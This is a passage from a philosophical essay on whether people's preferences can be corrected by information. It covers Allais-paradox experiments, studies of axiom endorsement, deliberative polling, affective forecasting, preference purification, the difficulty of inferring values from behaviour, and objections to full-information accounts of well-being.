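Street's theory is meant to explain how people can be wrong about their reasons even when they have all the facts right. Greif questions this by returning to Alex. Suppose Alex fully understands that smoking threatens the projects he has planned for his seventies, but says "To hell with it!" and decides to smoke for the rest of his life. Street can say that Alex is underestimating how much his health matters to him. But he may instead have changed his values, in which case he is making no mistake. Greif finds nothing in the theory that distinguishes these two possibilities.

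This may be a problem only about evidence. Greif assumes that a person is normally the authority on his own values, but Street measures a value's depth partly by how it connects with the rest of a person's standpoint, and one defiant remark won't break those connections. If Alex keeps buying timber for the boat he plans to build at seventy, and is frightened every time he coughs, he still has the values he had before. If he sells the timber and stops caring, his values have probably changed. In between, there may be months when it is unclear what Alex values, and so whether he is wrong.

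Greif adapts his next case from an argument by Gary Jaeger. A man once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. On Street's theory, he had a reason not to join if he held false beliefs about other races, or if he already cared about equality but suppressed that concern. If he had his facts right and was thoroughly racist, he had no such reason at the time, and Greif infers that he can't be right to regret joining.

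The inference is too quick, because the man can judge by his present values that what he did was vile without claiming that his younger self had a reason to act differently. Regret about harm to other people seems to need only the judgment that the act was vile. But he loses the ability to say that he ought to have known better, which many people who regret their past want to say.

Greif's last objection is that mistakes can change what is right for a person. Suppose a woman wrongly concludes that her love of painting conflicts with being a good mother, and she trains herself out of it. After some years, painting means nothing to her and serves nothing else she values. While she still loved it, she had a reason to paint and was wrong to think otherwise. According to Street's theory, she now has no reason to paint, although she would still have one if she had thought more clearly.

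## What people do when they are informed or shown their inconsistencies

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician. As Savage retold them, the first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage chose the certain $500,000 in the first and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

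Savage then found that his choices had broken an axiom of his own theory. Under this axiom, the sure-thing principle, people should ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they take. Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. For tickets 1 to 11, both choices are between $500,000 for sure and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage decided he would rather have the sure money, so he reversed his second choice and wrote that he had corrected an error.

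Savage corrected his preference in Allais's problem by his own standards, since nobody told him how much risk to take. But he had also published the axiom that his original choices violated, so he had a reason to defend it. Allais thought those choices were perfectly reasonable.

### Arguments on both sides

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave 29 people Allais's problem, using imaginary money. They then gave those who had violated Savage's axiom an argument like Savage's for it, and those who had followed it an argument like Allais's against it. Everyone then chose again, and 17 of the 29 ended with Allais's pattern, which violates the axiom. In a second experiment, new participants read and rated both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom more highly, but most of them then followed the axiom in Allais's problem. Benjamin,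 Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call these results puzzling.

A later test at a German university had 147 participants and used real money. Sixty broke the principle at first, and 32 of those switched to following it after reading the case for it. But of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading the case against it, so the total number breaking it went from 60 to 61.

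If a third or more of readers change their minds after reading an argument for either side, the change is weak evidence that their first choice was a mistake, because some people may go along with whatever they have just read. There was one sign of real correction, though, among the few participants who had started with the reverse of Allais's pattern, for which nobody has offered a good defence. Sixteen people moved from that pattern to following the principle, and only two moved the other way.

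### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six axioms without giving any arguments. Each axiom was presented as a rule, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries, and participants could either let the rule determine a choice for them or choose for themselves. For example, under the transitivity rule, someone who had picked A over B and B over C would get lottery A instead of C. Participants chose to use the rules about 85% of the time. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would pick C over A. Participants accepted those only about 10% of the time.

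Participants then chose among lotteries that the experimenters had picked because they often lead people to break the axioms. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had endorsed and their choices, and let them change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything alone. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

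| What people did about a conflict | With an axiom (468 conflicts) | With an opposite rule (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, because people who could see both the rule and their choices usually gave up the choices rather than the rule, if they gave up either. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to correcting people by their own standards, because participants had picked the rule themselves and decided which of the two to give up.

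Results varied widely between axioms. When people had broken transitivity, they changed their choices in 66% of cases and dropped the axiom in 5%. The most popular rule was to choose one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of beating any given prize, yet people left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Some were probably tired, and some may not have understood why their choices broke the rule.

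A follow-up with 500 people online suggests that at least some of what looks like correction may be deference to a rule that people only half understand. It tested only the independence axiom, under which a preference between two gambles should not reverse when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Participants also saw the opposite rule, that the preference should always reverse, which makes no sense as a policy. Fewer people endorsed it than the axiom, 25% against 75%. But people who had endorsed either rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it equally often, 31% of the time. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the axiom as to drop it. Those who scored above average did each about equally often.

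### One decision shown in two ways

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented essentially the same decision in several forms, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. If a student chose differently between forms, they showed the student both answers on a computer and asked whether it made sense for them to differ, but never stated the axioms as rules. They also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed, to measure how often people change an answer just because they are asked about it.

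The 237 students who came back for a second session some weeks later revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the others. Their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and their cycles of preference fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

The figure for cycles is less impressive than it looks, because students could remove a cycle without thinking there was anything wrong with it. They were told on screen that the computer could not work out how to rank their options, and were asked whether they would like to rank them themselves. Anyone who agreed automatically removed the cycle. More than half of the students had said earlier that they could imagine preferring one prize to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

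The students' own explanations are also mixed. When they revised an inconsistent pair, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms, reasoning that thinking helped the students understand their preferences. But the second answer could equally describe a new preference that the experiment had created. One test is whether the same person gives the same answers twice. The students' first answers matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2%, which is only a small movement towards stable preferences.

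One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe alternative. After two sessions of reconsidering, they did so as often as at the start, in about 14% of possible cases. The hypothetical job applicant with cyclic preferences could escape the charge of irrationality if she sincerely cared which contracts she had turned down. These students seem to have a similar concern, and they kept it after repeated challenges.

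Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording may have pushed people towards consistency. The on-screen text used "but" to join a student's differing choices in two questions, and they now recommend "and".

### Mistakes and deliberate violations

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the early results overstated how many violations people regard as mistakes. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that sensible rules had looked better than they should because participants saw them alongside absurd ones. They also thought that the older experiments hid people's reasons for breaking the rules. In their experiment in Bonn, they left out the absurd rules, called the others "choice assistants", and let participants revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule.

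They picked lotteries in which a person might break an axiom to avoid regret. In one pair, both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is slightly better overall. But the same random number determines both payouts, and in a fifth of draws the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to learn they had missed the €30 might prefer the second.

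Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms with 237 participants in Bonn, who let the axiom choose for them 61% of the time on average, well below the 85% in Ohio. Counting each participant's handling of each axiom as one case, about a quarter of cases showed a violation that the researchers could classify clearly. They judged about 70% of these violations to be intentional and 30% to be mistakes. Transitivity followed the same pattern, although it had done very well in Ohio.

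The label "intentional" may be too generous. It applies to anyone who broke an axiom, still broke it after the chance to revise, and did not endorse the axiom at the end. That would also include people who did so because they didn't understand the axiom or wanted to finish quickly. The experiment also doesn't show that participants broke the axioms because of regret. About half of them saw the lotteries in a layout that made the possible regret harder to notice, and they chose and revised in much the same way as the others.

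The other study, *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), reanalysed the Ohio data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. It confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that they see their violations as mistakes for only two of the six: transitivity, and the rule that adding a third option should not change one's choice between the first two. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other axioms are harder to follow, so people may not recognize a violation even when someone points it out.

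### Learning more about politics

Experiments on how information changes people's views usually concern politics, because researchers can ask many people the same political questions before and after they learn something. In September 2019, a project called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, to a hotel in Texas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefing papers on subjects such as immigration and health care, discussed them in small moderated groups, and questioned experts. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same surveys without attending.

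*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reports large changes among those who attended. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democrats became less keen on some expensive programmes. Given the control group, that week's news is unlikely to explain these changes.

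The study can't show which part of the weekend changed the participants' views. They learned facts, but they also spent days with friendly strangers who disagreed with them, under moderators who encouraged everyone to be reasonable. A man who softened his view of immigration may have learned that deportation would cost more than he thought, which is the kind of correction Ron made about his medicine. Or he may have liked the immigrant in his group, which might also have taught him something true, or might only have made him embarrassed to give a harsh answer.

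Statistical studies avoid social pressure by estimating the effect of information without informing anyone. *Uninformed Votes* (Bartels 1996) used surveys from six American presidential elections in which interviewers had rated how much each person seemed to know about politics. Bartels estimated how votes varied with age, income, religion and other characteristics among people at different levels of knowledge. He then calculated how a poorly informed voter would probably have voted with the same characteristics but the highest level of knowledge. On average, a person's chance of voting for a given candidate differed from this "fully informed" figure by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but presidents seeking re-election, or their parties, still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

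Scott Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy opinions, measuring knowledge with factual questions. On some issues, the estimated change in opinion was large enough to turn a minority into a majority.

These estimates assume that an uninformed woman, once informed, would think like informed women who share her measured characteristics. But people who follow politics closely may differ from her in other ways, such as how much they enjoy an argument or how loyal they are to a party. "Fully informed" also means only as well informed as the best-informed people in the survey, who could name more politicians but may have known no more than she did about how a new tax would affect her.

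### Predicting one's own feelings

People can also be wrong about how they will feel when they get what they want. In *Immune Neglect*, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. They expected the decision to make a big difference to their happiness. Former assistant professors who had got tenure and those who had been denied it reported much smaller differences. Gilbert and colleagues argued that people overlook how good they are at coming to terms with bad news.

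Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) objected that such studies often ask two different questions. Someone asked to predict how she will feel if she is refused tenure thinks about her feelings about the refusal. Years later, the researchers ask how happy she is in general, when she may be thinking about her children or her garden. Gilbert and his colleague Timothy Wilson replied that the error remains in studies that avoid this problem.

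Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer (2019) used a long-running German survey that asked the same people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. People who had recently been widowed underestimated how well they would recover, and people who had recently married overestimated how satisfied they would be.

As with the woman who wanted to marry her high school sweetheart, learning of such an error corrects a preference only if the preference depended on the prediction. The survey can't show which newlyweds married in order to be satisfied with life.

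### The inner rational agent

Many economists use findings like these to work out what people would have chosen without their errors, and then judge policies by those hypothetical choices. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent with stable, consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They say there is no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

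A cafeteria customer takes whichever dessert is at the front, fruit on some days and cake on others. An economist may say that she has a true preference between fruit and cake, and that the display interferes with it. Infante and his co-authors ask what reasoning would lead her to that preference. She could know everything about sugar and make no logical mistakes, and still want cake more when it is right in front of her.

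One calculation by Benjamin and colleagues shows how purification works. They assumed that each student's real preferences fit a standard version of expected utility theory and counted every departure from it as error. On that assumption, the variance of the errors fell by about 70% over the two sessions. Because every departure counted as error, the calculation could not have shown that a student's real preferences violated the theory.

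They defend the general approach more cautiously, citing the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who thinks that economists can talk about underlying preferences without believing that they exist inside a person. On his view, purified preferences are an account of what matters most to someone, which that person can accept or dispute. This is a good answer to Infante and his co-authors, but it leaves economists with no purified preference to appeal to if the customer says that she just likes whatever looks nice on the day.

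### The same choices from different values

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed that the difficulty is more general. They asked how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. If people were perfectly rational, their choices would be a good guide. Since they aren't, the machine has to work out both what they value and what mistakes they make, using only the behaviour that the two together produce.

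Suppose the customer's choice depends on how much she values each dessert, plus a bonus of 2 for whichever one is at the front. The two accounts of her below use invented numbers.

| | She values fruit at 1 and cake at 0 | She values cake at 1 and fruit at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit at the front | Fruit 3, cake 0: she takes fruit | Fruit 2, cake 1: she takes fruit |
| Cake at the front | Fruit 1, cake 2: she takes cake | Fruit 0, cake 3: she takes cake |
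| Without the bonus | She would take fruit | She would take cake |

Both accounts fit everything she does, but they differ on which of her choices is the mistake. On a third account, she values convenience and makes no mistakes. Watching her for another year won't help us tell which account is right if the display always has this effect.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any pattern of behaviour is consistent with any set of values if we can assume whatever errors make them fit. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest are absurd. One is that a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Another is that she wants the opposite and always chooses what is worst by her own standards.

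In practice people do better than this, because they bring in other assumptions. A friend who hears the customer complain every afternoon about having eaten cake will conclude that she would rather have had fruit. The friend is assuming that her complaints are better evidence of what she values than her choice of lunch, and her behaviour doesn't prove this. Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly make a similar assumption, that when people revise their decisions to remove a conflict, the original decision was a mistake. This is plausible for someone who has understood the conflict, but it would also mean that the people online who changed their lottery choices to fit a senseless rule had been mistaken in their original choices.

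## Whether anyone could be fully informed about possible lives

On a full information account, whether the cafeteria customer really prefers fruit or cake depends on which she would prefer if she knew all about both. She can learn about the desserts by eating one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. But Rawls and Railton wanted their theories to cover careers, marriages and whole lives, and a person gets only one life. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, and the philosopher Connie Rosati published a companion argument in 1995. Both thought nobody could have the knowledge an ideal advisor needs.

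### Why reports are not enough

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to become a concert pianist or take over her uncle's hill farm. Her advisor, Ruth-Plus, could begin by reading a perfect record of both lives, including every concert, injury and bank statement.

This would leave out what each life is like to live. As Shemmer explains the requirement, a person choosing between two films needs to know how each would affect her, and she can learn that only by watching them. Ruth-Plus might read that Ruth would find lambing exhausting and wonderful and still imagine it wrongly, much as people who have never tasted pineapple can't learn the taste from a description. Sobel held that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them. If he is right, Ruth-Plus has to live both as a pianist and as a farmer.

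### Living one life after another

The simplest arrangement is for Ruth-Plus to live the lives in turn and remember them all, but each life would then affect how she experiences the next. Someone who remembers a hundred first kisses can't learn from the next one what a first kiss is like for a novice. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of President Kennedy's assassination. If all of a person's possible lives included it, the news would fully shock her only in the first one she lived.

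If Ruth-Plus farms after a career as a pianist, she will farm knowing what it is like to play to a full hall. The actual Ruth would farm without knowing this, and might be content partly for that reason. Ruth-Plus would therefore learn only what farming is like for a retired pianist. If she farmed first, that would alter her experience of performing in the same way. Don Loeb added that repeated experience could leave an advisor bored, bitter or indifferent.

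This is also a problem for Mill's competent judges. A woman who has lived in a city and then in a village knows what village life is like after the city. We may learn little from her preference about someone who was born in the village and never left.

Sobel describes how people who test ice cream might reduce such effects by cleansing the taster's palate between flavours and changing the order of the samples. To do the same for whole lives, Ruth-Plus would have to forget each one before starting the next.

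### Forgetting each life

In this version of the theory, Ruth-Plus lives each life as though it were her only one, and all her memories return at the end. Campbell compares this to dreaming. A dream seems real while it lasts, and after waking, the dreamer can remember it and tell it apart from other dreams and from waking life.

Sobel's main objection is that once Ruth-Plus's memories return and she can compare her lives, she no longer has the outlook she had in any of them. Until then she can't compare them, because she knows only the life she is in. Suppose that as a farmer she won a rosette at the county show and thought it the best day of her life. Now that she also remembers playing at Carnegie Hall, the rosette may strike her as touching, or a bit silly. She can recall how happy she was, but she has to decide how much that day matters as someone who has lived lives the farmer never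 knew about.

A defender could reply that the farmer overrated the rosette because she knew so little else, and that Ruth-Plus now sees it correctly. But Ruth-Plus might equally have become jaded. A believer in objective value can say whether the rosette was trivial, but a subjectivist has to explain why the outlook of someone who remembers every life should determine how much the rosette was worth to someone who lived only one.

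Sobel also suggested that the process might drive the advisor insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like Ruth to be a standard for Ruth's good would go mad, and then nobody would fit the stipulation. This objection seems weaker than the first because it depends on how much a mind can bear, and defenders of the theory already allow the advisor powers of thought that no human has. The first objection would remain even if she had a stronger mind, since she still would not know how to weigh the rosette.

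Another solution could be to replace the single advisor with several. In a 2013 essay on Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, LessWrong forum contributor crazy88 and a co-author imagined a parliament of versions of the same person, developed along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to forget anything, because the pianist and the farmer are different members.

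The essay concedes that no member of this parliament could compare her own life with all the others, so each may misjudge what is valuable in it. That could defeat a theory of what a person's good is, which has to be right in every case, but it may be tolerable in a method for estimating what a person values, which only has to be accurate enough to be useful. So even if Sobel's argument defeats full information as a definition, people may still learn a lot by imagining better-informed versions of themselves.

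### Characters that exclude one another

Rosati's argument would apply even if forgetting worked perfectly. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains it with a choice between two flavours of ice cream. Someone will have the same tastes afterwards whether she picks licorice or peach. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them.

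Normal people can fully appreciate an obtuse life or a sympathetic one only if they already have the right character for it. An obtuse man may enjoy telling his friends their faults, partly because he never notices them wince. An advisor who notices can't enjoy it as he does, but if she doesn't notice, she can't appreciate the sympathetic life. If she could take on either character at will, she would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

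Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. Campbell replies more directly, using the example of a person who could become either a sadist or a philanthropist. He admits that nobody could simultaneously feel the sadist's delight in causing suffering and the philanthropist's delight in relieving it. But he points out that people compare chocolate and strawberry even though nobody can fully taste both at once.

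This answers anyone who thinks that comparing two points of view requires occupying both at once, but it doesn't fully answer Rosati. The ice cream taster judges both flavours with the same palate, whereas an advisor who has been a sadist and a philanthropist must judge the two lives with some character or other. The sadist's pleasures will horrify her if she judges as the philanthropist, and the philanthropist's will seem feeble if she judges as the sadist. Campbell also considers an advisor who is obtuse whenever she isn't living someone else's life, and suggests that experiencing so many perspectives would make her less obtuse. It probably would, but then making the comparison has changed her character, which was Sobel's complaint.

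Shemmer accepts that the argument defeats Railton's formula as Railton stated it. He says his own final reading of the formula avoids the objection, but he doesn't explain how. Presumably it does so because, on that reading, the advisor can recommend only what she could justify from the person's existing desires and from facts that others could check, so she doesn't need to appreciate what it is like to live every life.

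### Experiences that change what a person wants

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Having a child often does both, whereas tasting a durian for the first time usually only teaches someone what it tastes like. Paul also imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it, and they say it is marvellous and that no human could understand why. But they now have vampires' tastes, so it is unclear how much weight she should give their enthusiasm.

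Paul mainly asks how a person can choose rationally before such an experience. To calculate expected utility, a woman deciding whether to have a child needs to assign a utility to being a mother. But she doesn't know what it would be like for her, or whether to use the preferences she has now or those she would have afterwards. Paul suggests that she could choose based partly on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

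The first difficulty doesn't refute a full information account. Such an account is about what would be good for the woman, and there could be a fact about that even if she couldn't know it. If anything, her ignorance is why she might want an advisor who had tried both lives.

The change in her preferences is a more serious problem for the theory. Perhaps as a mother she would be sure that having the child was best, and without children she would be equally sure that she was right not to. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by Bykvist, gives a harder case, in which a man knows that whether or not he marries, he will prefer the other life. He already knows how he would react to each life, so telling him more about marriage won't help. Even if one mind could know both lives perfectly, the theory would still have to say which of these preferences the advisor should have.

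### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell thinks the advisor can do her job if we simplify it. She lives two of a person's possible lives, forgetting each in turn, then remembers both and says which felt better on the whole. If she can't tell, she may repeat them as often as she likes. Because she forgets, every repetition is like the first time, so she doesn't get bored as Loeb feared. If she still can't tell, she calls the two lives roughly equal.

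A life scores two points for each comparison it wins, one for each rough tie and none for each loss. The scores are needed because rough equality isn't transitive. Suppose life X is too close to Y for her to separate them, and Y is too close to Z, but X is clearly better than Z. Then the scores are:

| Life | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
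| Z | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

The ranking is X, Y, Z. Campbell claims only that rankings made this way will be accurate, not that they will be perfectly precise. Suppose every life has a true level of satisfaction, and the advisor calls a tie only when two levels are within some fixed distance of each other. Then the scores will never put a less satisfying life above a more satisfying one. He expects different advisors to agree, because each life already has a level of satisfaction for them to detect. He remarks that even a lab rat might be able to press levers to indicate which of two experiences was more satisfying.

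This works because Campbell asks the advisor which life was more satisfying, instead of which one she wants the person to have. He asks this because he is defending an account of how good a life feels from the inside. He admits that the two answers may differ. The most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and he hopes that most people's advisors wouldn't want it for them.

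The return of the memories is much less of a problem for measuring satisfaction, because how good Ruth's day at the county show felt doesn't depend on what Ruth-Plus thinks of rosettes now. But on the usual kind of full information account, the advisor's preference is supposed to make a life better, not detect which life is better, so her outlook when she forms it matters a great deal. Allowing her to be imprecise doesn't help, because she may have a definite preference for the concert hall that comes from having seen too much.

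So Campbell's method gives a workable advisor to hedonists, who think that a life is good to the extent that it feels good. As he points out, they don't need her, since the lives would differ in satisfaction even if nobody compared them. Subjectivists can use his ranking only to the extent that a person wants her life to feel good. It might determine which life is best for Ruth, but not for a novelist who would accept twenty miserable years in return for one good book.

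### Whether the advisor needs to know what lives are like

In his 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa rejected the first step of Sobel's argument. He thought an advisor could assess a life by knowing true statements about it, and he doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, Ruth-Plus does not need to live any of the lives, and the problems about memory and character do not arise.

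Tupa's view is plausible for many choices. A man who has never broken his leg knows enough to prefer not to break it. The statements available to Ruth-Plus also include facts about Ruth's reactions, such as that she would love lambing, feel lonely for three winters, and at sixty not want to change places with anyone. If Ruth wants work she will love, Ruth-Plus can recommend the farm without having felt any of this herself.

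It is less plausible when the person has no existing desire that the facts would help satisfy. An advisor who had only read about the busy man would know that a month in a monastery would lead him to value silence. But knowing this is different from valuing silence, and the advisor might feel no more drawn to it than the busy man does.

Tupa's reply is therefore easier to accept on theories that require only relevant facts, such as Harsanyi's, than on Mill's, which requires judges to have experienced both pleasures. Lewis's theory falls between them, because it relies on full imagination, and some things may be impossible to imagine without having lived them. But people can imagine one thing at a time, so nobody has to remember every possible life.

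### Comparisons that people already make

Sobel's argument may seem to rule out comparisons that people can easily make. Nobody has to live two lives to know that it would be better for a man to spend thirty years in a job he likes than in prison for a crime he didn't commit. If comparing lives required impossible knowledge, nobody could know this.

But Sobel can accept that people make easy comparisons correctly, because success in easy cases doesn't show that there is a method for every case. Anyone can see that a computer program consisting only of the instruction "stop" will stop, although Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will. A full information account also has to explain what makes the easy comparison correct. If the explanation is that a fully informed advisor would prefer the job, and no such advisor could exist, the comparison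 may still be correct, but the account hasn't explained why.

The theory can give a partial explanation. The advisor would almost certainly not choose the prison, whatever order the lives came in and whichever character she ended up with. A defender could say that one life is better than another for a person when every reasonably informed version of that person would prefer it. This version of the theory doesn't need the impossible advisor, but it may not rank the piano and the farm.

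### Settling for less information

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require people to know everything about their options. If "fully informed" meant knowing all that one is capable of knowing, he thinks she might accept such a theory. She writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Brandt's test had a similar limit. Some limit seems necessary, because an advisor who knew every future event would already know what she would prefer and have nothing left to work out.

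With such a limit, we ask what Ruth would prefer after learning what she could actually learn. But the limit can exclude the knowledge that matters. The obtuse man may be unable to appreciate what his friends feel, so his best-informed preference might still be to keep insulting them, even if he would have liked the other life better.

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) drops the information requirement and holds that a person's good consists in getting what she actually desires. He denies that a desire should count for less merely because a false belief caused it. The man who took up running for his asthma and came to love it illustrates why. Murphy also thinks his theory can handle desires that rest on false beliefs.

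Sobel's and Rosati's arguments don't apply to this theory, because it has no advisor. But it has the same difficulty with the busy man as Street's theory does, since silence isn't good for him until he wants it or something it would bring him.

Sobel did not go as far as Murphy, and still argued in 2009 that subjectivists have good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones, because informed desires respond to what an option would be like. People can become better informed about an option without knowing every life they might lead. Ruth would understand hill farming much more accurately if she spent February with her uncle.

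## Whether correction leads to a single answer

Suppose Ruth does spend February with her uncle, and then learns everything else she can about hill farming and playing the piano. She may end up with a clear preference for one of them. But if learning the same things differently could have led her to prefer the other, it is hard to say that either preference is the corrected one. Philosophers call this indeterminacy, and it is worse than ignorance because no fact settles which of several answers is right.

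Unlike someone who believes in objective value, a subjectivist who defines the better life as the one she would want after learning the facts can't say that one way of learning them misled her.

### Picturing the same facts in different ways

Brandt asked people to represent the relevant facts as vividly as possible. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, each with a different effect on their desires. So there may be no single answer to what someone would want after representing the facts vividly.

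Suppose Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the money would probably save several lives if he gave it to a charity that fights malaria. If he pictures one feverish child and her mother, he may want to give the money away. If he pictures all the children who will die of malaria whatever he does, his gift may seem hopeless, and he may buy the piano. Both pictures are accurate and can be vivid, so he can't choose between them by following Brandt's instructions.

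Much smaller differences, such as a change of wording, can also affect what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same.

Someone defending Brandt could ask people to use every accurate representation. This may work for the patients, who can see that the two descriptions say the same thing. It works less well for Denny, because his two pictures draw his attention to different truths, and he still has to decide how much each should affect him. He also has to consider them in some order, and the order may matter.

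### February and the lambing season

Suppose Ruth's desire to farm has a strength of 0.2 and her desire to play the piano stays at 0.45. A February on the farm would halve whatever desire to farm she had at the time. A lambing season would add 0.4 to it.

| Order | Start | After the first experience | After the second | After many repetitions of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, then lambing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | close to 0.8 |
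| Lambing, then February | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | close to 0.4 |

Ruth ends up preferring farming to playing the piano if February comes first, and the piano to farming if lambing comes first. She has the same two experiences either way, so her final preference depends on their order. This is called path dependence.

Brandt also asked for repetition, but here repetition widens the gap between the two results. If Ruth's desire to farm starts at x, one round leaves it at x/2 + 0.4 when lambing comes last and at x/2 + 0.2 when February comes last. Over many rounds, the first figure approaches 0.8 and the second 0.4, so the gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Her starting desire also stops mattering, since she would approach the same two figures whether she began by hating the farm or longing for it. This should trouble anyone who wants the corrected preference to be hers.

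The order of experiences does not always matter. If lambing tripled Ruth's desire instead of adding to it, she would end at 0.3 in either order. Whether real desires are path dependent is therefore a question for psychology. Kanwal and Tran review research on one likely cause. After choosing an option, people often come to value it more and the rejected option less, especially when their first preferences were weak or uncertain. So if Ruth has little idea what she wants, whichever life she tries first may gain an advantage, and people in her position are the most likely to look for correction.

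Beliefs don't have this problem, at least in theory. If Ron reads two reports on his pneumonia drugs and updates his probabilities correctly, he will end up with the same ones whichever report he reads first. If the order changes the result, he has made a mistake in reasoning. There is no comparable rule for how much a lambing season ought to add to an intrinsic desire, so a defender of full information can't dismiss the effect on Ruth as the same kind of mistake.

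We could average the results of the two orders, which gives 0.4, so Ruth should play the piano. Or we could say that she should have the experiences in the order they come in the calendar year, and then she should farm. The two rules give different answers, so someone has to choose which rule to use.

### A procedure that is right for everyone

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure for idealizing people. We could look for one that is right regardless of what the person thinks of it, use the one the person now favours, or use the one they would favour after being idealized. He finds serious problems with all three.

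Even full information, which seems the best candidate for a procedure that is right for everyone, leaves Ruth to decide what to do with what she knows. The job applicant with cyclic preferences could know everything about her three contracts and still have several ways to repair the cycle. If Hume was right that people can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, they can't work it out from all of them either.

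Theorists therefore add further conditions, such as calm, empathy or freedom from bias. Carlsmith asks why people should trust what they want when calm over what they want when heated. A man may want to forgive his brother when calm but break off contact when angry. Anger may make him exaggerate what his brother did, but calm may make him forget it too easily. Bias is also hard for a subjectivist to define. Scales are biased if their readings differ from the true weight, but a subjectivist believes there is no true value to compare a desire with.

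Simple theories have done well in physics, where people can check the results. One suggestion is to borrow standards from such subjects, so perhaps people should also prefer simple principles when they work out their values. But simple theories did well by helping physicists find truths that don't depend on people, so their success gives Ruth no reason to simplify what she cares about.

It is also hard to say which influences a good procedure should exclude. We might exclude any persuasion that would have worked whatever its message, as hypnosis might. But that rule would also exclude the attachment children form to whichever town they grow up in, which few people would want to lose. The rule also misses persuasion that works because of its message. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the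 same to her. Before reading it, she would say that it would corrupt her, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a way of life that suits her better. Nothing independent of her attitudes seems to settle which view is right.

### The procedure a person favours

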